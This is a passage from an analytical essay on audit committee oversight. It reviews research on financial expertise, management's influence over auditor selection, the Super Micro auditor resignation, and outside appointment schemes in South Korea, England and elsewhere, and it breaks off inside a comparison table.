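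*Inexpert Supervision*, a field study of corporate boards, also found in interviews with directors and auditors that a powerful and uncooperative management can reduce a board's oversight to a formality. In that case, adding an expert to the audit committee would not remove the main obstacle.

### Do better-run companies choose experts?

Self-selection is a problem here, as in the research on independence, because companies with honest managers may be more willing to put an accountant on the audit committee than companies with something to hide.

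Agrawal and Chadha tried to answer this objection. They argued that if well-managed companies tended to choose experts, companies with experts should have been more profitable. But operating performance over the previous three years was essentially unrelated to whether a company had an expert. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because profitability is a poor measure of honesty. Agrawal and Chadha also considered whether experts might reduce restatements by helping companies hide problems rather than prevent them. They thought this unlikely, because independent directors have little to gain from a cover-up and would risk their reputations.

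DeFond and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by looking at a change within each company, since a company that was always honest was already honest before the announcement. But companies choose when to appoint an expert. It is also unclear why the reaction was stronger at well-governed companies. Good governance may help an expert do the job, or investors may doubt that a badly governed company intends to listen to one.

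Badolato and colleagues found that when the membership of an audit committee changed, expertise tended to increase more at companies where the risk of irregularities had been higher the year before. If risky companies are more likely to add experts, simple comparisons will make experts look less useful than they are. In the raw data, companies with irregularities had a larger share of experts on their audit committees than other companies, perhaps because large companies have more of both.

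The direction of the bias may have changed over time. Before the Act, a company that appointed an accountant usually did so because it wanted one. Afterwards, companies with weak accounts had more reason to appoint one to reassure investors. The large difference Agrawal and Chadha found probably doesn't reflect the effect of experts alone. But several studies with different designs found differences in the same direction, and it seems more likely than not that accounting expertise helps somewhat.

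Newer research on American companies can't easily settle the matter because few audit committees now lack an expert. *Inexpert Supervision* examined 1,000 recent proxy statements, the documents companies send to shareholders before a vote, and every company disclosed that it had financial experts on its board. Almaqoushi and Powell (2017), in *Audit Committee Quality Indices, Firm value, Internal Control and Financial Reporting Quality*, condensed dozens of facts about audit committees between 2002 and 2012 into 15 factors. Only three were significantly related to the company's market value, and financial expertise was not one of them. But market value is a very indirect measure of whether the accounts are reliable, and expertise can't explain much of the difference between companies when nearly all of them have it.

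### Why Congress required only disclosure

Congress required every audit committee member to be independent but left financial expertise optional, although on this evidence expertise seems to matter more. The research shows little benefit from independence beyond a majority of members. However, hardly any of this research existed in 2002, and Section 407 includes no reason for the choice.

There are good practical reasons for not requiring companies to have a financial expert. As the case of the former chief executive shows, expertise is a matter of degree, unlike the Act's tests of independence. Under a requirement, an exchange would have had to delist companies over disagreements about how closely somebody supervised a CFO. Any company can find a director who takes no fees from it, but in 2002 many small companies doubted that they could find an accountant willing to serve.

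Some commenters went further and told the SEC that a committee needs no expert because it can hire one. Section 301 gives it the money to do so. But an adviser mostly answers the questions that directors think to ask, and the SEC considered the ability to ask the right questions one of the main reasons for having an expert on the committee. *Audit Committee Financial Expertise, Competing Corporate Governance Mechanisms, and Earnings Management* supports another argument for leaving expertise optional, which is that companies should be free to combine governance mechanisms as they choose.

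In practice, disclosure worked almost like a requirement to have an expert. Governance Intelligence's *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades* (2005) reported that 91 percent of S&P 500 boards identified at least one financial expert in 2004, up from 21 percent in 2003. The number of named experts rose from 146 to 832. Part of this increase was relabeling. The rule first applied to financial years ending in mid-July 2003 or later, and many companies gave the title to directors they already had. But companies also recruited new directors, as nearly half of the experts who joined an audit committee in 2004 were new to the board.

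It seems few companies wanted to tell investors that nobody on the audit committee was an expert. The broad definition made that disclosure easy to avoid. If the SEC had kept its first definition, fewer companies would have complied so quickly, but investors would have learned more from the title of financial expert.

### Cybersecurity and the auditor as teacher

Audit committees increasingly oversee subjects that financial experts know little about. In 2024, 64 percent of S&P 500 companies said their audit committee was responsible for overseeing cybersecurity risk, up from 59 percent a year earlier, according to the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms. In the sample of 1,000 proxy statements, fewer than 15 percent of companies disclosed having a director with cybersecurity expertise.

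*Inexpert Supervision* describes how boards oversee cybersecurity when directors lack expertise in it. The researchers interviewed 20 directors, some of whom had cybersecurity expertise, and 18 executives and consultants who advise boards on cybersecurity. Directors without expertise took the job seriously and followed recommended practices, such as hearing regular reports from the company's chief information security officer. But they tended to ask superficial questions, such as "How are we doing?", or whether an attack they had seen in the news could happen to their company. Some boards relied on the security officer to teach them the basic concepts, the goals of the security program and even how to oversee it.

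The experts widely believed that security officers sometimes filter what they tell the board. Directors without expertise were less likely to see this as a problem and less able to notice it, and they generally thought their oversight was adequate. These directors didn't know enough to disagree with the security officer. They were not deferring to a dominant executive, since security officers are not especially powerful within a company. The people interviewed were not a random sample, and the experts among them had some interest in saying that boards need more experts. But security officers agreed that filtering was a problem, which makes the claim more believable.

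The American Accounting Association's *Corporate Governance and the Audit Process Revisited* summarizes interviews with 21 experienced partners at the four largest audit firms, who reported that audit committees often rely on their auditors to teach them about cybersecurity. An auditor is probably a better teacher than the company's security officer, because it has less to hide about the company's defenses. But the committee is supposed to judge the auditor's work and decide whether to keep the firm, and it can't easily judge work on a subject the auditor taught it.

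In 2022 the SEC proposed that companies disclose whether their directors have cybersecurity expertise, much as they do for financial expertise. The proposal was controversial, and the SEC dropped it from the final rule in 2023. An audit committee can still hire its own security adviser under Section 301, but directors who believe they are already doing the job well have little reason to look for one.

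## Who chooses the auditor in practice

Section 301 gives the audit committee formal authority over the auditor. Whether the committee also has actual influence depends on whose choice prevails when its members and the company's executives want different firms. If the CFO's preferred firm regularly gets the job, the CFO has most of the influence, even though the committee casts the vote.

Open disagreements of this kind are rare, so influence is hard to observe. A committee that has approved ten proposals from the CFO in a row may be deferring to the CFO, or the CFO may have wanted a more lenient firm each time but expected the committee to refuse it. In the second case, the committee has real influence even though it never rejects a proposal. Companies don't have to publish how they select an auditor, so researchers have relied on interviews, a few selections they could reconstruct in detail,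 and statistics on which firms companies hire.

### How management keeps its influence

Vandennieuwenhuysen (2024), in *The Auditor Selection Process*, a doctoral thesis, reviewed 91 studies of how organizations select auditors and concluded that management has the most influence. The SEC's rule leaves most of the steps before the final vote open to executives, who can affect the result in at least five ways:

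- They can decide when to seek bids. A CFO who dislikes a strict auditor can suggest that it is time to compare prices, and one who likes a lenient auditor can let the contract run on. Pacheco-Paredes and colleagues (2017) found that the arrival of a new chief executive or CFO affects when in the year a company changes auditors, which suggests that executives have some say in the timing.
- They can draft the request for proposals, the document that lists what the company wants from an auditor. A Dutch CFO explained that these documents all look much the same, so there is generally little for the audit committee to add.
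- They can screen the bidders, sometimes without meaning to. Because a firm can't audit a company whose financial systems it is designing, executives who give such contracts to the auditor's main competitors may leave the committee with very few candidates.
- They can control access. Bidders need to learn about the company to estimate the work, and the person who answers their questions can help some of them more than others.
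- They can recommend a winner. Directors who meet a few times a year need a good reason to reject the advice of people who have spent months on the search.

Executives also have innocent reasons to run the search. They work with the auditor every day and have the staff to do it, while most committee members have other jobs. A conscientious CFO looking for a competent auditor can follow the same five steps as a dishonest CFO looking for a lenient one, so a search run by management is only weak evidence that the audit will be worse.

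### What auditors and directors report

For *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010), Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed 30 managers and partners from three of the four largest audit firms. They had done similar interviews in 1999 and 2000, before the Act. The auditors now thought that audit committees had more influence over hiring and firing auditors than before, but still less than management. Many committees were also reluctant to settle disputes between management and the auditor, although this is the one oversight task that Section 301 names.

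Auditors still describe something similar more than twenty years after the Act. The 21 Big Four partners in *Corporate Governance and the Audit Process Revisited* averaged nearly 27 years of experience. According to the American Accounting Association's summary, they considered audit committees more diligent, independent and technically capable than in earlier periods, and they spoke informally with committee chairs more often. But they reported that the chief executive or CFO often had the most "actual influence" over hiring and firing the auditor, and that auditors and management typically settled contentious accounting questions before the committee heard about them.

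Auditors of most listed companies must now describe in their public report the matters they found especially difficult to audit. The partners said that audit committees sometimes press auditors to limit the wording to protect sensitive information. Even a committee that is fully independent of the executives can therefore have its own reasons for wanting an auditor to say less.

Directors give a somewhat more favorable account. For *The Audit Committee Oversight Process*, Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2009) interviewed 42 members of American audit committees. Many said they did the job the law gave them and avoided committees that existed only for show, but the researchers found signs of both ceremony and real oversight. Vandennieuwenhuysen lists the study among the evidence for management's influence, though. The 22 experienced directors in *The Effectiveness of SOX Regulation* (Cohen,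 Hayes and colleagues, 2013) thought the Act had improved the committee's monitoring. But they said management took an active part in starting and running the selection of an auditor, and they disagreed about how far the committee should go in resolving accounting disputes.

Directors and auditors each see only part of the process. The law requires directors to make the decision, which gives them a reason to say that they do. Auditors spend far more time with management than with the committee, and they aren't present when directors discuss them. Both accounts can also be true. A committee member who chose freely between two finalists may sincerely believe the committee decided, even if the CFO picked the finalists.

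The auditors' opinion matters more for the argument about incentives, because the earlier inequality depends on how likely the auditor thinks it is that speaking up will lose the client. A partner who believes that the CFO decides still feels pressure to stay silent, even if that belief is wrong. A committee that makes its own decisions therefore has to convince the auditor that it does, and the partners' answers suggest that many committees have not.

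Committee members may also want some of the same things as management. *The State of Audit Quality Perspectives and Empirical Evidence* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) examined what these directors look for in an auditor. A record of accurate opinions explained more of their choices than any other measure of audit quality. But how well the auditor communicates with management and the committee mattered about as much, and the difference was not statistically significant. A committee that gives so much weight to communication will naturally ask the CFO which firm is easiest to work with.

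### Inside the selection process

*How Do Regulatory Reforms to Enhance Auditor Independence Work in Practice?* (Fiolleau, Hoang and colleagues, 2013) is a detailed study of one company's search for an auditor. The company invited bids when the lead partner on its audit was due to rotate off. The audit committee already had the legal authority to choose the auditor.

The company's vice president of finance was the bidders' single point of contact and passed information between them and their evaluators. The audit committee chair met with every bidder but used the meetings to give them insights about the CFO. The committee saw its role as monitoring the process, not driving it. The bidders tried to stand out by repeatedly showing how responsive and committed they were to management. The committee delegated the decision to management, and the company changed audit firms. It chose the lowest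 bid, although it had claimed that price was not a main reason for the search.

The bidders' behavior is good evidence about this company, because they stood to lose money if they courted the wrong people. They concluded, correctly, that management would decide. One company is too small a sample to show how common this is.

Vandennieuwenhuysen's thesis includes a similar but broader study of eight large Dutch companies that changed auditors between 2019 and 2022. The research team interviewed 29 people, including executives, committee members and audit partners, and collected internal documents. Under European rules, the audit committee is responsible for the selection and must recommend at least two candidates and say which it prefers. The Dutch governance code gives management only a supporting role.

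Management was nevertheless the most influential party in every case. The search teams typically included the audit committee chair and the CFO, but most of their members came from management. Management also conducted most of the interviews with bidders, and in almost all cases only one committee member attended the final presentations. At one company, each team member had one vote, which gave the audit committee only a quarter of the votes.

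Most of the committee members were comfortable with this. One said that if the committee sets proper criteria, management can carry out the process. But the formal criteria often had little effect on the choice. Seven of the companies used scorecards to rate the bidders, and in two cases the firm with the highest score did not win. One company's form stated that the highest score would not determine the winner. People at these companies thought the large audit firms were about equally good, so they chose mainly by personal fit, which only a few of the scorecards measured. A committee that sets the criteria may therefore have little control over which firm is chosen.

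It isn't clear whether choosing by fit makes audits worse. Vandennieuwenhuysen argues that a good working relationship can improve an audit, since people share information more readily with an auditor they trust. But a CFO may think an auditor fits well because the auditor rarely objects. The thesis cites an experiment by Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2015) that supports this worry. Under mandatory rotation, auditors who could interact informally with management put in less effort and were less skeptical of its explanations.

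In one of the eight cases, the audit committee's representative overruled the CFO's strong preference for one firm in favor of another with a better reputation. The company was highly visible, and the committee worried about what outsiders would think. This case seems to have been unusual, but it shows that a committee can use its authority. CFOs at other companies may have avoided such a conflict by proposing only firms the committee would accept.

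The researchers found the companies through audit firms, which may have suggested clients they got along well with, and they interviewed no committee member at two of the eight companies. A more important limitation is that the law required seven of the companies to change auditors regularly, and six of those changed because they had reached the legal time limit. The cases therefore show who picks a replacement, but they provide very little evidence about who could dismiss an auditor for objecting to the accounts.

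The Netherlands Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) noticed the problem before the European rules took effect in 2016. It surveyed 60 directors at 96 listed companies and interviewed 15, and concluded that the CFO's influence on the choice of auditor often went beyond organizing and advising, according to Mondaq's *Audit committee can play stronger role in financial reporting and auditing*. The AFM (2021) later recommended that audit committee members chair the selection team and make up a majority of it. Most of the eight companies would have had to reorganize their teams to follow this advice.

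### Executives who used to work for the auditor

Interviews and case studies cover few companies, and people may describe their own influence inaccurately. *Management Influence on Auditor Selection and Subsequent Impairments of Auditor Independence* (Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux and colleagues, 2015) avoids both problems by looking at which audit firms companies hired. Many executives once worked for a Big Four firm. If these executives influence the choice of auditor, their companies should hire the executives' old firms more often than other companies do.

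The study covered 2,145 appointments of Big Four firms from before and after the rule that put audit committees in charge.

| | Share of appointments that went to the firm |
|---|---|
| An executive had worked for the firm, before the rule | 47.8% |
| An executive had worked for the firm, after the rule | 47.3% |
| No such tie | 25% |

A company choosing at random among the four firms would also have a 25 percent chance of picking any one of them. So if 100 companies each had a former KPMG accountant in a top job, about 47 would hire KPMG, compared with the 25 expected otherwise. If the extra 22 appointments came from the executives' influence, and the Act had ended that influence, the share should have fallen to about 25 percent, but it fell by only half a percentage point. The simplest explanation is that executives kept about as much influence as they had before the Act.

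However, familiarity with an audit firm can influence the choice without any pressure on the committee. A CFO who trained at KPMG knows its methods and many of its people, which could make the audit run more smoothly, and a committee with complete control over the decision might choose KPMG for that reason. Kmieciak (2023) studied companies whose leaders had received an entrepreneurship award from Ernst & Young (EY), which went to leaders at an average of 0.7 percent of public companies a year. These companies were more likely to hire EY afterwards, and auditor and client were better matched. The award may have created goodwill toward EY, but it did not seem to lead companies to a worse choice.

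The comparison also calls for caution because many boards and committees already had formal authority over the choice of auditor before the Act, so the rule changed less at those companies than its wording suggests. The measure also excludes executives who have influence but never worked for a Big Four firm, so it would not show if the Act reduced their influence. The stable share of 47 percent is therefore strong evidence that ties to a firm still matter, but weaker evidence that the Act changed nothing.

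Dhaliwal and colleagues then examined whether audits were worse when companies hired an executive's old firm. They found no consistent harm. These companies did not have larger abnormal accruals and were no more likely to meet or beat analysts' forecasts, but their auditors were less likely to give a going-concern opinion.

This exception is worrying because an auditor who owes the job to the CFO may hesitate to write that the CFO's company is failing. But an auditor who communicates well with management might learn sooner about a new loan or a buyer for the business, and so give fewer false warnings. To separate these explanations, one would have to check whether, among companies that received no warning, those in the exception went bankrupt more often than the others. If they did not, the missing warnings may have been unnecessary.

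Research on other kinds of ties is less reassuring. In *The Impact of CEO/CFO Outside Directorships on Auditor Selection and Audit Quality*, Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2020) studied executives who get to know an auditor while sitting on another company's board. The executives' own companies were more likely to hire that auditor, and audit quality then fell. The difference could be that these ties are current, whereas a CFO may have left an audit firm decades ago.

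Berglund, Draeger and Sterin, in *Management's Undue Influence over Audit Committee Members*, compared how long executives and committee members had served, rather than looking at ties to audit firms. Their theory was that a chief executive who has run the company for twenty years can easily sway a new director. Vandennieuwenhuysen's review counts their results among the evidence that audits get worse as management gains influence. This measure applies to almost any company, but long-serving executives differ from new ones in many other ways, some of which could also affect the audit.

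### The CFO, the chief executive and the fee

*Who Makes the Decision?*, a dissertation on the period after the Act, found that influential chief executives were associated with higher-quality auditors and influential CFOs with lower-quality ones. Studies often treat management as a single decision-maker, which would hide this difference. Chief executives who also chaired the board seemed to offset the CFO's influence, but they also opposed changing auditors when the company's reported earnings were less reliable and more audit work was needed.

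The difference is plausible because the auditor mostly examines the work of the CFO's department, and the CFO usually has to budget for the audit. A chief executive is less involved in the accounts and may care more about how investors see the company. If this is right, an audit committee choosing an auditor should be more cautious about the CFO's advice than about the chief executive's, even though it usually works with the CFO.

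The CFO's influence also affects the fee. Beck and Mauldin (2014), in *Who's Really in Charge?*, studied audit fees during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, when many companies wanted to cut costs. Fees fell more at companies with powerful CFOs and less at companies with powerful audit committees. This is better evidence than an ordinary comparison because companies did not choose when the recession would put pressure on their costs.

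By law, the committee approves the fee in every case, so the difference reflects actual influence. A strong committee seems to protect the auditor's budget, which also suggests that committees are more than a formality. A lower fee doesn't always mean a worse audit, since a CFO may cut waste or get a better price. But a deep cut is especially risky in a recession, when companies have more losses to hide.

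### Signs that committees matter

A comparison with companies the rule doesn't cover also suggests that it has some effect. Vandennieuwenhuysen's review describes a study by Esplin, Jamal and Sunder (2018) of 11 private companies in Canada that had recently hired an auditor. Top management, usually the chief executive, made the choice at all of them. At listed companies the committee at least takes part and can occasionally overrule the CFO. But private companies are also smaller and have fewer outside investors, so the law is only one of the differences.

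Jenkins and colleagues (2019), also in the review, found that audit committees at mutual funds and other investment companies were substantially involved in hiring and keeping auditors, while committees at other public companies did much less. Directors of American funds have had the job of choosing auditors since the Investment Company Act of 1940. Boards may take decades to start using a legal power routinely, but funds also have simpler accounts, so their directors can judge an audit with less help from management.

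Committees may do the most good when they pay attention to the partner who will lead the audit. Downes, Draeger and Sadler (2021) studied companies that voluntarily disclosed their committee's role in selecting this partner. More involved committees selected more rigorous partners, and audit quality was higher. Companies that volunteer this information probably have better committees than average, so the benefit at a typical company may well be smaller.

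The case studies largely miss dismissals, but a statistical study of 2,393 observations linked stronger audit committees to fewer dismissals of auditors. This fits Carcello and Neal's earlier finding that independent committees protected auditors who had warned that a company might fail. Fewer dismissals are not always a good sign, because a committee might keep a weak auditor out of habit. A strong committee might also choose well the first time and have no reason to change. The number of dismissals also can't show whether the committee or the CFO made the decision.

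Investors seem to care about the committee's actual power in some circumstances. In *The Impact of the Auditor Selection Process and Audit Committee Appointment Power* (2018), Gold, Klynsmit and colleagues ran an experiment with 118 experienced investment professionals, varying how much power the committee had over the appointment and whether the company had to change auditors or invite new bids regularly. The professionals responded favorably to a powerful committee only when the company faced one of these requirements. Perhaps they thought the power to choose means little if the company can keep the same auditor indefinitely.

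### Super Micro loses its auditor

Super Micro Computer, an American maker of servers for AI and other uses, hired EY in 2023 to replace Deloitte. In July 2024, during its first audit of the company, EY told the audit committee it was concerned about governance, internal controls, and whether the company was communicating with it openly and completely. The board set up an independent special committee to investigate, with help from the law firm Cooley and forensic accountants. Up to this point, the process worked as the Act's supporters would have wanted, because the auditor took its concerns to the directors and the directors did not leave the matter to management.

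EY resigned on 24 October, before the investigation ended and without completing an audit. It wrote that it could no longer rely on what management and the audit committee told it, and that it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". It also questioned whether the board, including the audit committee, was able and willing to act independently of the chief executive, Charles Liang. Super Micro disclosed the resignation six days later, and its shares fell by about a third that day.

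The company disagreed with EY's decision and said it did not expect to restate its accounts. In December, the special committee reported that it had found no evidence of misconduct by management or the board, that the facts it had examined did not support EY's conclusions, and that the audit committee had acted independently. The special committee did recommend replacing the CFO. Super Micro hired another large firm, BDO, and in February 2025 filed its overdue accounts with a clean opinion from BDO and no restatement of earlier years. The company also reported material weaknesses in its internal controls.

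The clean opinion is the best evidence for Super Micro's side, because BDO knew others would examine its work closely. The special committee's report is weaker evidence, because EY had questioned the independence of the board that created the committee. EY never published the information that led it to resign, so outsiders can't tell whether it saw something serious or overreacted. The weaknesses in internal controls support part of EY's original complaint, but not its claim about the audit committee.

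EY lost trust in the committee that is supposed to protect the auditor from management. It had nobody else inside the company to turn to, and it chose to give up the client. If EY was right about the committee, the Act's independence tests can easily miss such a problem. Even if EY was wrong and the committee was doing its job, the committee failed to convince its own auditor of that.

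## Appointment by shareholders, regulators or other outsiders

If an audit committee defers to management, or its own auditor stops trusting it, one remedy is to let someone outside the boardroom choose the auditor. This could be the shareholders, a regulator, a public body set up for the purpose, or an insurer. Outside appointment had good results in the laboratory and Gujarat experiments, and the SEC's rule allows it in countries where a court or government body is responsible for choosing the auditor.

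Having an outsider pick the audit firm may change little if management can still narrow the work or decide whether to rehire the firm. Rehiring matters because auditors often bid below cost for a new client and recover the loss later, when they know the company's books and their rivals don't. For example, an auditor that loses $300,000 in the first year and earns an extra $100,000 in each later year has to keep the client for three more years to break even.

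Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez (2020) explain in *Addressing the Auditor Independence Puzzle* that the effect of an auditor's expected future profit from a client depends on who decides whether to keep the auditor. When management decides, it can use the prospect of that profit to make the auditor lenient. If shareholders decided, the profit would act as a bond, which the auditor would forfeit if they caught it colluding with management.

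### Shareholder votes

American law doesn't require shareholders to vote on the auditor, but more than 90 percent of the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, ask them to ratify the choice anyway. The audit committee keeps the legal responsibility, so shareholders can vote against the auditor in protest, but their vote doesn't dismiss it. European Union law requires shareholders to vote on a proposal from the audit committee. The company pays the auditor in both cases.

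Rejections seem rare, although Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez give no rate. They write that shareholders at best ratify a choice that management or the committee has already made. A vote can still have some effect if companies avoid proposing a firm that would embarrass them, but it gives shareholders no say over the scope of the audit.

The law also makes it harder to punish an auditor in the middle of its term. An American company that dismisses its auditor must disclose the dismissal and describe any disagreements with the auditor. In the EU, a company needs proper grounds for a dismissal, which don't include a dispute over accounting, and must explain its decision to the regulator. But the EU rule doesn't cover a company that waits for the auditor's term to end and then hires another firm.

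Coffee, who suggested that managements may prefer a perfunctory audit, wants to give shareholders a real choice of auditor. A regulator would grade auditors, and investors who together hold perhaps 10 percent of a company could nominate a rival firm. Coffee expects hedge funds to make these nominations because they like to present themselves as the shareholders' champions.

Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez doubt that this would work. Big investors such as BlackRock and Vanguard need auditors themselves, usually from the Big Four, and may not want to antagonize them. Finding the best firm for one company also takes research that a passive investor may not want to pay for. Public grades would reduce that cost, but they would not show which firm understands a particular industry.

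### Companies with a controlling shareholder

In most countries, a family or another large shareholder controls the typical listed company. A shareholder vote then lets the controlling shareholder choose the auditor, even though the auditor may most need to watch that shareholder. At Parmalat, an Italian company whose fraud became public in 2003, the auditors failed to uncover huge transfers to the controlling family.

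Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez propose that controlling shareholders abstain, so that a majority of the others elects the auditor. They would treat anyone with at least 30 percent of the votes as a controlling shareholder, along with anyone who can appoint or remove directors holding a majority of the board's votes. Shareholders who act together would count as one shareholder. If a family owned 55 percent of a company, the holders of the other 45 percent would decide, so holders of just over 22.5 percent could choose the auditor against the family's wishes.

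This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the board or the audit committee would still negotiate the terms of the audit. The proposal requires them to negotiate in good faith, which is hard to check. A family that dominates the board could accept the minority's auditor and then press for a small fee and a narrow audit. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez would also put more representatives of public investors on the audit committee, which would help if those members took part in the negotiations.

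Some minority shareholders may also have a conflict of interest because they do business with the audit firm. The proposal would require them to disclose this and would bar them from voting if the conflict is severe. It would not change the vote at companies without a controlling shareholder.

### South Korea's first attempts

*Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Kallapur and Rho, 2013) describes several systems that South Korea has tried. Until 1984 the accountants' professional institute assigned an auditor to each company. Audits had a bad reputation, which observers blamed on auditors having no incentive to improve. Companies could then choose their own auditors, but audits kept their bad reputation, which observers now blamed on unrestrained competition.

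In 1991 the regulator began to designate auditors for selected companies, such as those that had changed auditors for unacceptable reasons or had published seriously misstated accounts. It ranked audit firms mainly by size and companies by assets, then matched the top firm with the top company, the second firm with the second company, and so on. A company could not predict which firm it would get.

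Bae and colleagues studied the years 1993 to 2008 and found no consistent improvement under designated auditors. Abnormal accruals were larger, and the auditors worked fewer hours. They were not significantly more likely to depart from a standard clean opinion. Results were mixed on whether companies just met profit targets.

Kim and Yi (2009) had found smaller abnormal accruals at companies with designated auditors than at companies that had never had one. Bae and colleagues reproduced this result, but it changed when they also compared the designated companies with themselves in other years. They concluded that Kim and Yi had probably measured a difference between two kinds of company rather than an effect of designation.

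Comparing a company with itself is usually better, but here it could hide a real benefit. The regulator stepped in when a company was in trouble, and a troubled company is likely to have unusual accruals whoever audits it.

Designated auditors also had a reason to please management, because a designation usually lasted only a year or two and the company could then choose to keep them, as 53 percent of companies did. Bae and colleagues looked separately at designations that lasted more than three years, after which the auditor had to leave, and found similar results. This is some evidence that the hope of being rehired did not undermine the system. But auditors could not know at the start how long a designation would last, so they may still have hoped to be rehired.

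### Six free years and three designated ones

After an accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering came to light in 2015, South Korea extended designation to ordinary listed companies. Under a law that took effect in November 2018, a company that has chosen its own auditor for six years in a row must accept the regulator's choice for the next three. By 2021, more than half of listed companies had a designated auditor, according to Asia Business Daily. The regulator had kept its older power to designate auditors for specific reasons, which now numbered 27. It used this power for 1,295 companies in 2021, the newspaper reported.

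The company still pays the auditor, and the average fee at listed companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment*. Designation probably explains only part of the increase, since the same law revised the whole audit system and the first three-year terms didn't begin until 2020. But a company that can't switch firms has a weak bargaining position, and companies also complained of unreasonable demands from designated auditors.

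*Does excellence in corporate governance restrain audit fee* found that companies that went back to choosing their own auditor in 2023, when the first terms of the designated auditors ended, paid significantly lower fees. Either the designated auditors had overcharged, or the new auditors were cutting prices to win clients and might do less work.

The evidence on quality is mixed. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found that periodic designation was associated with better reporting. Their main measure was earnings smoothing, in which management makes profits look steadier than they are. Asia Business Daily reported that researchers who reviewed the system in 2023 found no significant difference in audit quality between the second and third designated years. That casts doubt on the need for a third year, but not on designation itself.

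The Korean Accounting Association suggested letting companies choose their own auditor for nine years instead of six, arguing that audit quality would not suffer (Asia Business Daily, *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*). In 2023 the regulator said it had not decided whether to change either period (Asia Business Daily, *Periodic Auditor Appointment System '6+3' Remains Unchanged After Surgery*). Observers expected it to have trouble settling on a plan, partly because there was too little research.

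In October 2026 the regulator announced that it would examine the accounts of companies whose audit hours had fallen sharply (박, 2026, *금융위, 감사시간 급감 기업 연내 점검···회계사 선발인원도 재검토*). Audit firms were competing hard for clients, and companies were demanding lower fees because auditors now use AI. A month later, Edaily's *주기적 지정감사제 원점 재검토 앞두고…금융위, 저가 수임 감리 착수* (2026) reported that the regulator would start reconsidering periodic designation from scratch in 2027. Fees had risen a lot, and some studies could not confirm that audits had improved.

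### What designated auditors say they would do

Company data can't show directly whether designation makes an auditor feel freer to object. Tang, Ruan and Yang (2017), in *Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?*, asked 81 auditors in eastern China to judge an imagined case at a state-owned company. The auditor had proposed a correction big enough to affect whether the company kept its promises to its lenders. Some participants read that the company had hired them, and others that a government bureau had designated them. Tang and colleagues also varied the risk of a lawsuit.

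The designated auditors felt less pressure from the company, saw themselves as more independent and were more willing to challenge its accounting. Designation made a bigger difference when the risk of a lawsuit was low. This fits the earlier inequality, because an auditor who already expects a large penalty for silence needs less protection from dismissal.

*The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions*, a similar study with Korean auditors, found that designation may reduce aggressive accounting in a hypothetical case about writing down an asset.

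No auditor in either study risked losing a real client, and auditors may overestimate how firm they would be. The bureaus in the Chinese case also manage the state's holdings in companies, so they resemble a controlling shareholder as much as a regulator. Auditors might be less willing to object if the bureau itself wanted a flattering result.

### Local authorities in England

In England, a public body called Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA) appoints the auditors of most councils, police forces and fire services. More than 99 percent of eligible bodies have joined its scheme (PSAA, 2025). PSAA chooses the firms, holds the contracts with them directly (PSAA, 2026) and sets the standard fees, which the audited bodies pay. A council's finance director therefore can't cut the fee or replace an auditor who asks awkward questions. This arrangement gives PSAA more control than the Korean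 regulator has.

Many audits have nevertheless been late. Only 9 percent of local bodies received an opinion in time to publish audited accounts for 2020–21 by the deadline, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress update* (2023), and 12 percent did so the next year. The backlog grew to almost 1,000 audits.

The government then set deadlines for councils to publish their accounts, whether or not the auditor had finished. Auditors who ran out of time issued a disclaimer, meaning they gave no opinion. For 2024–25, 188 bodies, or 41 percent, received a disclaimer because of the deadline, and 183 received a clean opinion (ICAEW's *More local government bodies receive disclaimed audit opinions* (2026)). The number of disclaimers fell from 243 the year before, though 36 bodies had yet to publish. Returning to clean opinions takes time because an auditor can't easily rely on last year's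 figures if nobody checked them.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to central appointment, because almost every council is in the scheme and there is no proper comparison group. PSAA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* lists regulatory reforms and limited capacity among the causes. Only six firms were doing this work in 2022, and PSAA's bidding round attracted too few auditors, so it had to run another. Even then it secured only 96.5 percent of the capacity it needed, according to ICAEW's *PSAA uses supplementary procurement to appoint final auditors* (2022).

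The scheme seems to have dealt with management's influence but not with a shortage of audit firms. A body that appoints nearly all the auditors in a market also becomes responsible for keeping enough firms in it, and a mistake about fees or contracts can affect every council at once.

The government plans to move PSAA's work to a new Local Audit Office and to end councils' right to appoint their own auditors. PSAA says the government also wants to develop a public provider of audits, which could make the system less dependent on a few private firms.

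### Insurers

In *A proposed corporate governance reform*, Ronen (2006) suggests that companies buy insurance that compensates investors for losses caused by misstatements. The insurer would appoint and pay the auditor, since it would lose money if the accounts were false. The company would publish the amount of cover and the premium. Investors could then compare companies, since generous cover at a low premium probably indicates reliable accounts.

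In a hypothetical example, a policy covers $200 million of losses, and the insurer sees a 2 percent chance of paying the full amount, for an expected cost of $4 million. If $500,000 of extra testing would halve the risk, it would cut the expected cost by $2 million, so the insurer should order the tests. A CFO who has to stay within a budget might refuse to pay for them.

This is the only one of these arrangements in which the outsider has a direct financial reason to choose a wider audit. In *Financial Statements Insurance*, Dontoh and Ronen present a formal model in which companies seek better audits to lower their premiums, and money flows to the most efficient companies. But the argument is theoretical and depends on insurers being able to estimate the risk of fraud, which is rare and which managers try to hide.

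The company would also choose its insurer. If the auditor was too strict, management could look for another insurer the next year, although the new one would face the same losses and should charge for the risk. A bigger problem is that a company could buy very little cover. Ronen expects investors to treat this as a warning, but an insurer with so little to lose would have little reason to pay for a thorough audit of the companies that need one.

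### Control of scope and reappointment

The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can end the appointment | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shareholder vote | Shareholders approve a proposal | Company | Company, within legal limits | Lets owners object openly | Little, but a controller can decide the vote |
| Minority vote | Shareholders other than the controller | Company | Minority, if each renewal needs its vote | Takes the choice from the controller | Research by investors |
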